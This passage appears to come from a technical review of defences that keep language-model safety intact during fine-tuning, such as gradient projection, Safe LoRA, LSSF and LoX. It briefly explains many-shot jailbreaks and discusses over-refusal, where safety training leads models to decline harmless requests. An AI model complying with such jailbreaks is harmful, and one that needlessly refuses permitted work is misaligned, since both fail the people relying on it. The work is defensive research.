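*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tests a single safety example in the prompt. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests. The proposed defence adds one refusal after these examples and changes no weights. The researchers argue that the refusal acts like a corrective gradient step large enough to offset many harmful demonstrations. That would protect a model while the refusal is in the prompt, but it is not evidence that fine-tuning on one example makes the weights resistant.

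### Needless refusals

A few near-identical refusals can teach a model to refuse too much. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that fine-tuning on repetitive safety data often leads models to decline harmless requests. The safety data had less varied tokens than general instruction data, with an entropy of about 9.18 compared with 12.05. In bits, that is the difference between choosing evenly among about 580 tokens and among about 4,200. Pairs of neighbouring tokens were also much less varied, with a diversity score of 0.048 compared with 0.205.

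After being repaired with one refusal, repeated for ten epochs, all three models in the first table answered fewer harmful requests than they had before any fine-tuning. Some of this drop may be a real gain in safety, and some may come from a general tendency to refuse. Zhang, He and colleagues checked for side effects with tasks such as mathematics and database queries, which contain few requests that sound dangerous, so these checks would probably miss excessive caution about harmless questions.

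Another of their experiments demonstrates this risk. They moved the weights directly along the leading directions of the example's gradient, instead of training on the example, and varied the size of the move. Below 0.8 on their scale, the model still answered many harmful requests. Above 1.2, it refused so many harmless ones that task performance dropped rapidly. The best results came between 1.0 and 1.2, a narrow range that a developer could find only by testing both harmless and harmful requests.

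## Whether the protection stays valid as the weights change

Projection compares two gradients at one setting of the weights, and training then changes the weights. This can undermine the protection in three ways. The safety gradient may be zero when training starts, which leaves nothing to project against. A step that starts out orthogonal to the safety gradient may be long enough for the safety loss to curve upwards along it. Or a method may keep protecting directions it computed earlier, after the directions that matter for safety have changed.

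### A safety gradient that starts at zero

The KL loss in Yi and colleagues' SafeGrad has zero gradient until the first update, so SafeGrad starts to protect refusals only after the model has drifted a little.

A constructed example suggests that this delay does almost no harm to safety. Suppose that only one weight, $s$, matters for safety, that the safety loss is $50s^2$, and that the task pushes $s$ upwards with a constant gradient of size 1. With a step size of 0.001, the first step moves $s$ from 0 to 0.001 and raises the safety loss to 0.00005. The safety gradient, $100s$, is now 0.1 and opposes the task, so projection removes the whole push along $s$ and the drift stops. Without protection, 1,000 steps would raise $s$ to 1 and the safety loss to 50.

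Projection works here even though the safety gradient is tiny, because it uses only the gradient's direction. Adding the safety gradient to the task gradient would not stop the drift until $s = 0.01$, where the safety gradient, $100s$, is large enough to cancel the task's push and the loss is 0.005.

AdamW makes the initial drift somewhat longer, because its running average keeps part of the first gradient. With the usual settings, $s$ would move about six step lengths in total even if every later gradient along $s$ were zero, and the loss would reach about 0.002, which is still negligible next to 50. A loss based on written refusals avoids the delay.

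### Error within a step, and directions that turn

A second constructed example shows a more serious problem. Let the safety loss be $50(s - 0.1u^2)^2$, where $u$ is a weight that must increase for the model to learn the task. The loss is zero along the curve $s = 0.1u^2$ and rises steeply on either side, forming a curved valley. Near $u = 0$, the valley runs along $u$, and only $s$ matters for safety. As $u$ grows, the model stays safe only if $s$ rises too.

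Suppose a method identifies $s$ as the sensitive direction at $u = 0$ and holds $s$ at 0 from then on. The safety loss rises from 0.00005 at $u = 0.1$ to 0.5 at $u = 1$, ten thousand times as high. Smaller steps wouldn't help, because any path to $u = 1$ that keeps $s$ at 0 ends at the same point.

A method that recomputes the safety gradient can follow the bend. The table shows the loss at $u = 1$ for training that starts at $s = 0$, $u = 0.1$ and recomputes the protected direction at equal intervals of $u$.

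| How often the method computes the direction | Safety loss at $u = 1$ |
|---|---|
| Never again after $u = 0$ | 0.5 |
| Once, at $u = 0.1$ | 0.336 |
| 9 times | 0.005 |
| 900 times | 0.00006 |

If the method recomputes the direction at every step, the only remaining error arises within each step. A lower learning rate reduces that error, but it doesn't help if the method never updates the direction.

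The sensitive direction turns by only about 10 degrees between $u = 0.1$ and $u = 1$, and the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.98. The damage is still large because the valley is steep and the weights have moved far. A high cosine between old and new safety directions is therefore weak evidence that projecting out the old one still protects the model.

Both examples are invented, with numbers chosen to make the effects easy to see. They show what can happen, but not how large the effects are in a language model.

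### The argument of *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*

Springer and colleagues argue that curvature makes a model less safe even when fine-tuning starts in a harmless direction. They measure damage to a behaviour, such as refusing, by the fall in the average log-probability of the ideal answers. They assume that the original model gives every ideal answer exactly the right probability. The damage then equals the KL divergence from the original model, so for a small change $\Delta$ in the weights it is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, the same expression that approximates SafeGrad's loss.

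Their starting point is a puzzle. If only a few of a model's weight dimensions are sensitive, a step in a random direction should hardly touch them, and fine-tuning on unrelated data should be almost harmless. In practice it often isn't. They explain this with three premises, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- **Low-rank curvature.** The $d$ leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix $F$ hold nearly all of its curvature. Each has an eigenvalue of at least $\lambda$, and all the other eigenvalues add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$. These eigenvectors span the sensitive subspace, and $P$ is the projection onto it.
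- **Initial orthogonality.** The task gradient at the start has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so $\|P g_t\| \le \varepsilon$.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the task gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace. If $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, then $\|F^{1/2} P H_t g_t\| \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

The product $H_t g_t$ is the rate at which the task gradient changes as the weights move along it. Springer and colleagues study gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. After a time $t$ the weights have changed by

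$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g_t + \tfrac12 t^2 H_t g_t + O(t^3).$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, by the orthogonality premise. The second term does have one, by the coupling premise, so movement within the subspace grows with $t^2$. Damage grows with the square of that movement, so its leading term is $\gamma^2 t^4/8$, and doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

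Springer and colleagues suggest that this explains safety failures that seem sudden. If the task gradient overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start, damage grows with $t^2$ instead, which is faster at first but slower later.

### A gap in the fourth-power bound

The paper states the fourth-power law as a lower bound on damage early in training. But its proof subtracts an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the subtraction can cancel the whole bound.

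This happens in the bent valley. The safety loss is still $50(s - 0.1u^2)^2$, training starts at $s = u = 0$, and the task loss is $-u - 0.2su$. The only sensitive direction at the start is $s$, and the task gradient points entirely along $u$, so the first two premises hold. The third holds as well, because the coupling $\gamma$ is 2. The leading term predicts damage of 0.5 at $t = 1$, but the actual safety loss is about 0.00005. Training did increase $s$, as the theory predicts, but the weights moved almost exactly along the valley floor, where the safety loss is zero.

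In this example, a method that held $s$ at 0 throughout the same run would have ended with a loss of 0.5, and the fixed projection itself would have caused the damage.

An appendix to the paper allows the sensitive subspace to turn. In that case, the fourth-power law requires the coupling to exceed a constant that reflects how fast the subspace turns. The main result doesn't include this requirement, and the valley example doesn't meet it. Springer and colleagues describe the effect of turning as "constant-factor and lower-order corrections", but in their bound turning and coupling both contribute terms of order $t^2$. Without an estimate of the two constants for a real model, nobody can tell which term is larger.

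Despite the gap in the argument, a task gradient can turn towards sensitive directions during training, and the resulting damage can grow with the fourth power of time. But the paper's three premises don't prove its claim that this is inevitable.

### What the overlap experiments measured

To check the low-rank premise, Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix for each weight matrix separately, using the gradients of 100 safe answers, each randomly compressed to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell steeply, which fits the premise. But 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so the small sample guaranteed some of this concentration.

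They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and gave each fine-tuned model an overlap score. For a change $\Delta$ in a compressed weight matrix, the score is $\Delta^\top F\Delta$, twice the quadratic estimate of the damage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Before fine-tuning, the average rating was 1.24 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.11 for Llama-3.2-3B.

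| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics, 100 examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
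| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the overlap score separated the last three datasets from the first three. It did not clearly pick out the selected Alpaca examples, which an earlier study had chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. This exception matters because the theory is meant to explain why harmless content can be dangerous, and the selected Alpaca examples are the only dangerous set in the table with harmless content, since the financial and medical datasets contain bad advice. School mathematics also fits poorly. It made Qwen almost as harmful as the selected Alpaca examples did, yet it belongs to the group with low overlap.

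Under LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make the original Fisher matrix unreliable, or that second-order effects matter more under LoRA, but they tested neither explanation. The LoRA result limits what the experiments imply about projection, because SafeGrad and GuardSpace both train LoRA adapters.

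None of these experiments tested the fourth-power law. That would require measuring damage at several points in a run, and the overlap score uses only the total change in the weights. The score also can't show whether the task gradient overlapped with the sensitive subspace from the start or turned towards it later. The researchers didn't measure the coupling $\gamma$ because the calculation requires too much computation, and they didn't run any projection method.

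### Whether the theory applies to projected training

Even so, Springer and colleagues conclude that projection gives only temporary protection, because curvature will "systematically bend trajectories back into sensitive subspaces". Their drift theorem doesn't establish this, because it describes training without projection. Suppose a developer uses plain gradient steps and projects every one of them away from a fixed subspace:

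$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,(I - P)\,g_t(\theta_k).$$

Since $P(I - P) = 0$, the component of $\theta$ in the protected subspace never changes. Each projection removes the task gradient's component in that subspace, however sharply the gradient has turned towards it. With AdamW, the same holds if the method projects the optimiser's step instead of the gradient.

The remaining danger is that the sensitive directions turn, as they do in the bent valley. With $s$ held at 0, the loss there is $0.5u^4$, so it grows as the weights move along $u$, even though they never move in the original sensitive subspace.

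A method that recomputes the safety gradient at every step largely escapes this danger too. With infinitely small steps along a projected gradient $\tilde g$, the safety loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL_s}{dt} = -\langle g_s, \tilde g\rangle \le 0,$$

because projection ensures that the inner product isn't negative. Once the safety gradient is non-zero, the loss on the safety examples can't rise, however sharply it curves and however many sensitive directions there are. Real training has finite steps, noisy batches and an optimiser that changes directions, so the guarantee is only approximate. The loss of old behaviour in Ma and colleagues' experiment, despite a fresh constraint at every step, shows that the approximation can be poor.

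Springer and colleagues accept part of this point. They exempt projections that are "continuously updated to track the evolving sensitive subspace" from their criticism, so the criticism applies mainly to methods that compute a projector once, such as GuardSpace and NSPO.

Those two methods protect layer inputs. If GuardSpace's protection were exact, the protected directions would stay valid for the recorded prompts. It is probably approximate, so small changes in early layers can alter the inputs to later layers, whose projectors are based on the old inputs. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly these errors build up.

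### How often to recompute the protected directions

Sun and colleagues varied the refresh interval, the number of training steps between computations of the protected subspace. Their method, OGPSA, protects general abilities during safety training, whereas the usual aim is to protect safety during fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO for what works out to about 78 steps.

| Subspace recomputed | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | Resisting disguised requests (StrongReject) |
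|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1.57 | 63.22 | 73.43 | 63.60 |
| Every 2 steps | 3.49 | 59.89 | 72.36 | 80.59 |
| Every 5 steps | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.79 | 72.64 |
| Every 10 steps | 2.91 | 61.92 | 72.93 | 65.04 |
| Never | 1.50 | 60.81 | 74.93 | 65.07 |

On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,300 short factual questions, a subspace that the researchers never updated gave no protection. The gap between 3.35% and 2.91% is only 19 answers and could be chance, but the drop to 1.50% is too large to be chance.

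The other benchmarks don't follow the same pattern. Broad knowledge scores were highest when the subspace stayed fixed, and instruction-following scores were lowest with the most frequent updates. Resistance to disguised requests improved greatly with frequent updates, although OGPSA restricts safety training and there is no obvious reason it would make that training more effective. The paper reports no error bars.

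Supervised fine-tuning gave a clearer result. Recomputing the subspace every 5, 15 or 30 steps gave SimpleQA scores of 3.68%, 3.56% and 3.61%, compared with 1.02% for a fixed subspace and 0.79% without projection. This time instruction following showed the same pattern, with scores of 61.9% to 64.1% when the subspace was recomputed, 58.0% when it was fixed and 57.3% without projection. The run had about 234 steps, so computing the subspace eight times (every 30 steps) worked as well as computing it almost fifty times (every 5 steps).

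Sun and colleagues conclude that a fixed subspace becomes outdated as the weights change. But their result may have another explanation, because each update to the subspace also uses a new batch of reference examples. The fixed subspace depends on a single batch, while the updated one draws on many. A subspace computed from one noisy batch might protect factual recall poorly even if the weights never changed. A developer could separate the two effects by recomputing the gradients on the same batch each time, or by building the fixed subspace from many batches.

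In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code. Their method computes a safety subspace from the Fisher matrix of the LoRA weights, projects the task gradient away from it, and recomputes the subspace after each task. It also adds a KL penalty. They measured safety with a combined score for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of social bias.

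| Method | Safety score after three tasks |
|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 |
| SafeAnchor without updates to the subspace | 80.1 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 |

The first subspace, together with the method's other parts, still provided almost 90% of the benefit after two further tasks. Updating the subspace added five points, with a standard deviation of about one point between runs. This gain may not come entirely from keeping the subspace current, since each update merges the old directions with the new ones and so may protect more directions.

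SafeAnchor keeps its subspace fixed for roughly 940 steps at a time, far longer than OGPSA does, and loses about two points per task. Some of that loss may come from its KL penalty, which compares the model with the version from the end of the previous task, so any safety lost in one task lowers the standard for the next.

SafeGrad declined from 91.4 to 84.1, 76.2 and finally 67.4, which seems surprising because the method is supposed to recompute its safety gradient at every step. Guo, Wu and Yiu write that they recomputed it "per domain step". If that means once per task, they tested SafeGrad with an outdated gradient, and the decline supports frequent updates more than it counts against the method.

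A developer can use the safety loss on held-out examples to decide when to recompute the protected subspace, instead of fixing the interval in advance. If the loss rises even though every update avoids the subspace, the subspace is probably out of date or was incomplete from the start. SafeAnchor runs a similar check less often. After each task, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts, and if refusals have fallen by more than 5% of their original rate, it trains on safety and task examples for another 200 steps. This extra training was triggered after 3 of 15 tasks.

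### Guard models with a fixed subspace

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, studied guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. They computed a subspace of each guard's internal states that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and never updated it. Their method penalizes moving the internal states within that subspace instead of projecting gradients. The penalty's weight increases when the task and safety gradients conflict.

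They fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. The refusal rates in the table come from 20 harmful prompts, so each prompt counts for five percentage points. The last two columns show how far the internal states moved within the fixed subspace.

| Guard model | Refusals before | After fine-tuning | With the penalty | Movement after fine-tuning | Movement with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
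| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% | 48.6 | 30.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 25% | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% | 17.2 | 17.2 |

Granite Guardian's recovery shows that a subspace from the original model can remain useful throughout a short run of fewer than 200 steps. But the model's collapse after plain fine-tuning may not have been an ordinary loss of safety. The distance between its average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero, and all its outputs were incoherent, which would also be true if training had broken the model altogether.

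WildGuard is a better example of the risk of relying on a fixed subspace. It moved least within its subspace and still lost most of its refusals. The penalty barely changed that movement, but it cut the share of harmful requests that got through from 17.1% to 3.6% on a larger test set, below the original 9.2%. Movement within a fixed subspace therefore predicted safety poorly. Hossain and colleagues found that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts predicted it better. They did not try updating the subspace, so their results can't show how much of the remaining damage came from the subspace being out of date.

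### How far safety directions turn

Few studies have directly measured how much safety subspaces turn in weight space. Guo, Wu and Yiu compared theirs before and after each task and found a largest shift of 0.29, on a measure that gave 0.996 for random subspaces. The subspace clearly moved but remained recognisable, which fits the modest gain from updating it.

Other researchers have measured a refusal direction in the model's internal states, usually the difference between its average state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked this direction while fine-tuning three models to follow instructions. In all three, it drifted throughout training, and it drifted most in the early stages. If the weight directions that matter for refusals behave the same way, a projection method should update its subspace most often near the start.

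Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such turning coincides with a loss of safety. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German news summaries and science questions in sequence. Some runs also replayed 500 examples, made up of 350 harmful prompts and 150 harmless ones that might look suspicious. Replay trained the model either on written answers or to match the original model's logits. The table averages results over three task orders, and the cosine compares the final refusal direction with the original one.

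| Model and training | Cosine | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1 | 52.1 | 13.0 |
| Mistral, no replay | 0.737 | 69.6 | 3.9 |
| Mistral, written answers | 0.718 | 1.0 | 66.4 |
| Mistral, original logits | 0.976 | 46.7 | 18.1 |
| Llama, original | 1 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Llama, no replay | 0.891 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama, written answers | 0.827 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
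| Llama, original logits | 0.995 | 4.9 | 74.9 |

Without replay, the refusal direction turned by about 43 degrees on Mistral and 27 degrees on Llama, and both models became less safe. Replaying written answers turned it further and made both models much more likely to refuse. The amount of turning is therefore a poor measure of safety unless one also knows what caused it. Matching the original logits kept the direction almost unchanged, but Mistral still answered about half of the harmful requests, as it had originally.

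These are directions in internal states, and they can turn without an equal change in the weight directions that a gradient method protects. The effect of task order in the same experiment is more relevant evidence. Training Llama on the science questions raised the share of harmful requests it answered by 4.6 percentage points when they came first, and by 12.9 points in one order and 21.7 in another when they came last. On Mistral the pattern reversed, with a rise of 13.3 points when the questions came first and 3.7 or 8.4 when they came last. The damage from the same data depends heavily on the model's weights when training on it begins, so a conflict measured only on the original model poorly predicts the effect of that data later.

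## Whether safety has directions of its own

Shrinking a training update by 10% cuts both its first-order progress on the task and its first-order damage to safety by 10%. Projection is worth using only if it does better than this, by preventing much of the damage to safety while giving up little progress on the task.

For one small step against one safety gradient, safety nearly always has directions of its own, because the safety and task gradients are usually close to orthogonal. Over a whole training run, and for harmful requests outside the safety examples, the answer depends on how the model stores what it learned in safety training. A method can protect refusals with little effect on task learning if they rely on directions that ordinary tasks seldom need, but if refusals and ordinary skills share the same directions, protecting refusals blocks learning those skills.

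### Three meanings of "safety subspace"

SafeGrad and safety-preserving fine-tuning use gradients of a safety loss, which show how small changes to the current weights would affect refusals. Zhang and colleagues found in *Safety at One Shot* that these gradients are low rank.

GuardSpace uses the inputs each layer receives on harmful prompts. Hossain and colleagues similarly used a subspace of internal states for guard models. Before decomposing those states, they multiplied the difference between the harmful and harmless averages by five so that it would dominate the result.

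A third group of methods subtracts the weights of an unaligned model, usually the pretrained version, from those of an aligned model, the version trained to chat and to refuse harmful requests. Computing the difference requires no safety examples, but the difference captures every change between the two versions, including those that help the model hold a conversation and follow instructions.

The three can differ for the same model. For example, alignment training may have moved the weights far in a direction where the refusal gradient is now almost zero. Evidence about weight differences therefore doesn't necessarily apply to safety gradients, or vice versa.

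### Safe LoRA

An early method based on weight differences came from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*. It corrects a model after fine-tuning, without further training. For each weight matrix, let $V$ be the aligned weights minus the unaligned weights, and let $\Delta W$ be the change that LoRA has learned. Safe LoRA computes

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}$$

and compares $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$. If their cosine similarity is below a threshold, it replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$. The idea is that an update pointing away from the alignment directions is probably the unsafe part.

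The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. The usefulness score is a conversation rating out of 10, except for chat summaries, where it is the percentage overlap with reference summaries.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness: original | Harmfulness: LoRA | Harmfulness: Safe LoRA | Usefulness: original | Usefulness: LoRA | Usefulness: Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
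| 100 harmful examples | 1.06 | 4.66 | 1.06 | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| 1,000 chat summaries plus the 100 harmful examples | 1.06 | 2.63 | 1.30 | 34.0 | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| Alpaca | 1.06 | 2.25 | 1.09 | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.62 |

Safe LoRA may have scored well in the first row only because it erased the fine-tuning. $C$ rescales the update, so it isn't a true projection. Suppose $V$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.2 and 0.1. Its columns span the whole plane, so a true projection would leave the update (1, 1) unchanged. $C$ turns it into about (0.18, 0.04), which is 87% shorter. For the harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues applied $C$ to every matrix that LoRA had trained, and the resulting model scored almost exactly like the original on both measures.

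They also tried the exact projection, $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, which is slower to compute and did slightly worse. If $V$ is square and has full rank, this formula gives the identity matrix and changes nothing. The projection did change the model's behaviour, so either $V$ did not have full rank or the numerical inversion was inexact.

The chat-summary result is better evidence. Safe LoRA changed only about 11% of the layers in that test, and the model kept nearly all of what it had learned about summarising. Much of the damage was apparently in a few layers. Hsu and colleagues didn't test whether deleting the update in those layers, or projecting it onto random directions, would have worked as well.

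### A test with random controls

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, ran that kind of control on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They took the weight difference between the pretrained and aligned versions of each model and used singular value decomposition to rank its directions by size. With the $k$ leading directions as the columns of $U_k$, they split a finished fine-tuning update into two parts:

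$$\Delta W = U_kU_k^\top\,\Delta W + (I - U_kU_k^\top)\,\Delta W.$$

They then added only one part back to the aligned model and measured the model's behaviour. One control used $k$ directions drawn at random from the same weight difference, and the other used directions from a random matrix. They repeated the experiment with a second weight difference, taken from pretrained models they had trained only on safe answers.

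The researchers first fine-tuned one copy of the model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers. Neither update was concentrated in the leading alignment directions. The share of each update's squared length inside the subspace spanned by the top $k$ directions grew linearly with $k$, just as it did for the random controls.

The leading directions nevertheless affected both useful and harmful behaviour more than random directions did. On Llama-3.2-1B, the full mathematics update raised accuracy from 13% to 36%. Keeping only the leading quarter of directions gave 21%, and keeping either of two random quarters gave 16% and 17%. The full harmful update raised the average harmfulness rating from 2.80 to 4.07, on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the leading quarter gave 3.29, and the random quarters gave 3.11 and 3.05. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading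 directions are simply the ones to which behaviour is most sensitive.

The more realistic test used one dataset, with 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Accuracy and harmfulness fell together as Ponkshe and colleagues removed more directions. If harm had its own directions, filtering should have removed it and left the mathematical ability intact. Removing the leading alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

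The paper's tables for this dataset cover the opposite operation, keeping part of the update. Each cell below gives mathematics accuracy in per cent, followed by the harmfulness rating.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Whole update | Leading half kept | Random half of the alignment directions | Half from a random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 / 2.80 | 37 / 3.60 | 25 / 3.05 | 22 / 3.03 | 22 / 3.19 |
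| Llama-2-7B | 20 / 1.74 | 30 / 3.08 | 25 / 2.15 | 26 / 2.09 | 25 / 2.15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 / 1.47 | 73 / 1.99 | 65 / 1.69 | 64 / 1.62 | 64 / 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 / 1.30 | 81 / 1.96 | 75 / 1.60 | 76 / 1.46 | 75 / 1.48 |

On Llama-2-7B, keeping the leading half of the directions preserved half of the gain in mathematics but less than a third of the added harmfulness. Directions from a random matrix gave the same two figures, so the benefit came from shrinking the update rather than from the choice of directions, and it is not evidence for a safety subspace.

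These results cast doubt on Safe LoRA's assumption that the part of an update along the alignment directions is the safe part. On both Qwen models, keeping the leading half left the model more harmful than keeping either random half, with little or no advantage in mathematics.

Ponkshe and colleagues checked several other explanations on some of the models. Scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed under projection, so the lower harmfulness didn't come from a general loss of ability. Refusals of harmless requests stayed between 3% and 6%. Filtering one layer at a time didn't separate safety from learning either, nor did switching the safety training to DPO.

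### What overlapping subspaces can show

A safety subspace might still exist outside the leading alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the updates from useful fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning and alignment. In every layer of every model, some other pair overlapped more than the alignment and harmful updates did, although those two might be expected to share the most directions because they push safety in opposite ways. In the examples the paper highlights, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most.

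This is weaker evidence than the filtering test. It uses the overlap measure from *Safety at One Shot*, under which two updates can overlap completely and still have an inner product of zero. The useful and harmful updates also had the same starting point and training settings, whereas the alignment update came from a company's much longer training of a different starting model. That difference alone could make the useful and harmful updates look more similar to each other than to the alignment update.

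Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar overlap in the models' internal states. Mathematics prompts sometimes shared more directions with a set of harmful prompts than two harmful sets shared with each other. Harmful and harmless prompts can still be cleanly separated when their subspaces overlap. For example, if harmful prompts give the states (3, 1) and (4, 1) and harmless ones give (3, −1) and (4, −1), each pair spans the whole plane, so the subspaces overlap completely, but the sign of the second number tells the prompts apart. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that individual directions can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety and nothing else.

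### LSSF

The clearest evidence for separation comes from Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, who report a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from general abilities. Their method repairs a model after fine-tuning in three steps:

1. It trains a copy of the safe model on 500 harmful answers and subtracts the copy's weights from the original's. The result is a "safety vector", which points from the unsafe model to the safe one.
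2. It runs 128 harmful prompts with refusals through the safe model, decomposes each layer's outputs and keeps the main directions.
3. It projects the safety vector onto those directions and adds the result to the fine-tuned model.

LSSF therefore combines two of the meanings above, using a layer's activity on harmful prompts to select part of a weight difference. The number of directions it keeps varies by layer. If $p_i$ is the share of energy in direction $i$, the method keeps enough directions that their sum of $-p_i\log p_i$ exceeds a chosen fraction of the sum over all directions.

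In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training against jailbreaks. They then compared adding the whole weight change from that training with adding only its projected part.

| Percentage scored | Original | Whole change | Projected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 81 | 92 | 92 |
| Refusing direct harmful requests | 87 | 98 | 98 |
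| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.7 | 35.0 | 81.9 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 68.3 | 20.0 | 68.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.8 | 81.0 | 84.5 |

The projected part kept the whole safety gain and avoided the damage to other abilities. The same was true when fine-tuned models were repaired. After Llama was fine-tuned to sort questions by topic, adding an entire safety vector cut its accuracy from 63% to 25%. LSSF left accuracy at 64% and restored refusals to 99% or more.

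LSSF lacks the controls that Ponkshe and colleagues used. Projection shortens the safety vector, and a shorter vector might do less damage whatever its direction. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with DARE, which drops random entries of the weight change and enlarges the rest, and DARE preserved far less ability. But DARE is designed to keep the overall effect the same size, so it doesn't test the effect of shortening the vector. A fair control would scale down the whole vector, or project it onto random directions, until it was as short as LSSF's projected vector. None of the benchmarks in the table measures needless refusals.

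The evidence for stability is also indirect. Directions computed before fine-tuning still worked for repair afterwards, so they remained useful, but the sensitive directions may still have rotated during fine-tuning.

### LoX

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, strengthen a model before anyone fine-tunes it. They take the weight difference $\Delta W$ between the aligned and pretrained models and add an extra helping of its $k$ leading directions:

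$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\,U_kU_k^\top\,\Delta W.$$

The researchers set $k$ to the smallest number of directions that makes the pretrained model nearly as resistant to harmful requests as the aligned one. For a Llama-2-7B that they had aligned with DPO, six directions in each weight matrix were enough. With $\alpha = 1.25$, LoX cut the success rate of harmful requests from 52% to 7% after fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly collection, and from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, accuracy was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it.

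Strengthening every direction protected the model less well and produced meaningless text sooner, so LoX is good evidence that a few directions account for much of the refusal behaviour. It isn't evidence that those directions affect only refusal, because the alignment data covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, and Ponkshe and colleagues would also expect the leading directions to be powerful. On a version of the model aligned with about a third as much data, LoX raised the success rate from 69.3% to 81.3% for an attack that gives the model an obedient persona.

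Perin and colleagues explain the method by saying that fine-tuning counteracts the leading directions. They measure the share of the total weight change that lies in the safety subspace, and find that this share falls after fine-tuning. But the share can fall even when fine-tuning changes nothing within the subspace. Suppose alignment changes two weights by (3, 1) and only the first is in the subspace. The share is then 3 divided by $\sqrt{10}$, or 0.95. Fine-tuning that adds (0, 2) makes the total change (3, 3) and lowers the share to 0.71, although it leaves the first weight unchanged.

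### Whether separation depends on the training method

The way developers train safety may affect how separate it is from the model's other abilities. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts, using no general data. Training all the weights cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.05%, but the model's score on broad knowledge fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. With LoRA, jailbreak success fell to 0.45% and the knowledge score fell only to 53.5%.

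Mou and colleagues found that the LoRA safety update was largely orthogonal to the main directions of the original weights, more so than LoRA updates for code or finance. The safety update from training all the weights was not largely orthogonal to those directions. Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights in their fine-tuning, so their result may overstate how entangled safety is under LoRA. But a safety update that is orthogonal to the original weights' main directions could still overlap with the update from a customer's later fine-tuning.

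### AsFT's "narrow safety basin"

AsFT (Yang et al., AAAI 2026) also uses the weight difference, but during training. It splits each update into a part along the alignment direction and a part orthogonal to it, and adds to the task loss a penalty on the squared length of the orthogonal part.

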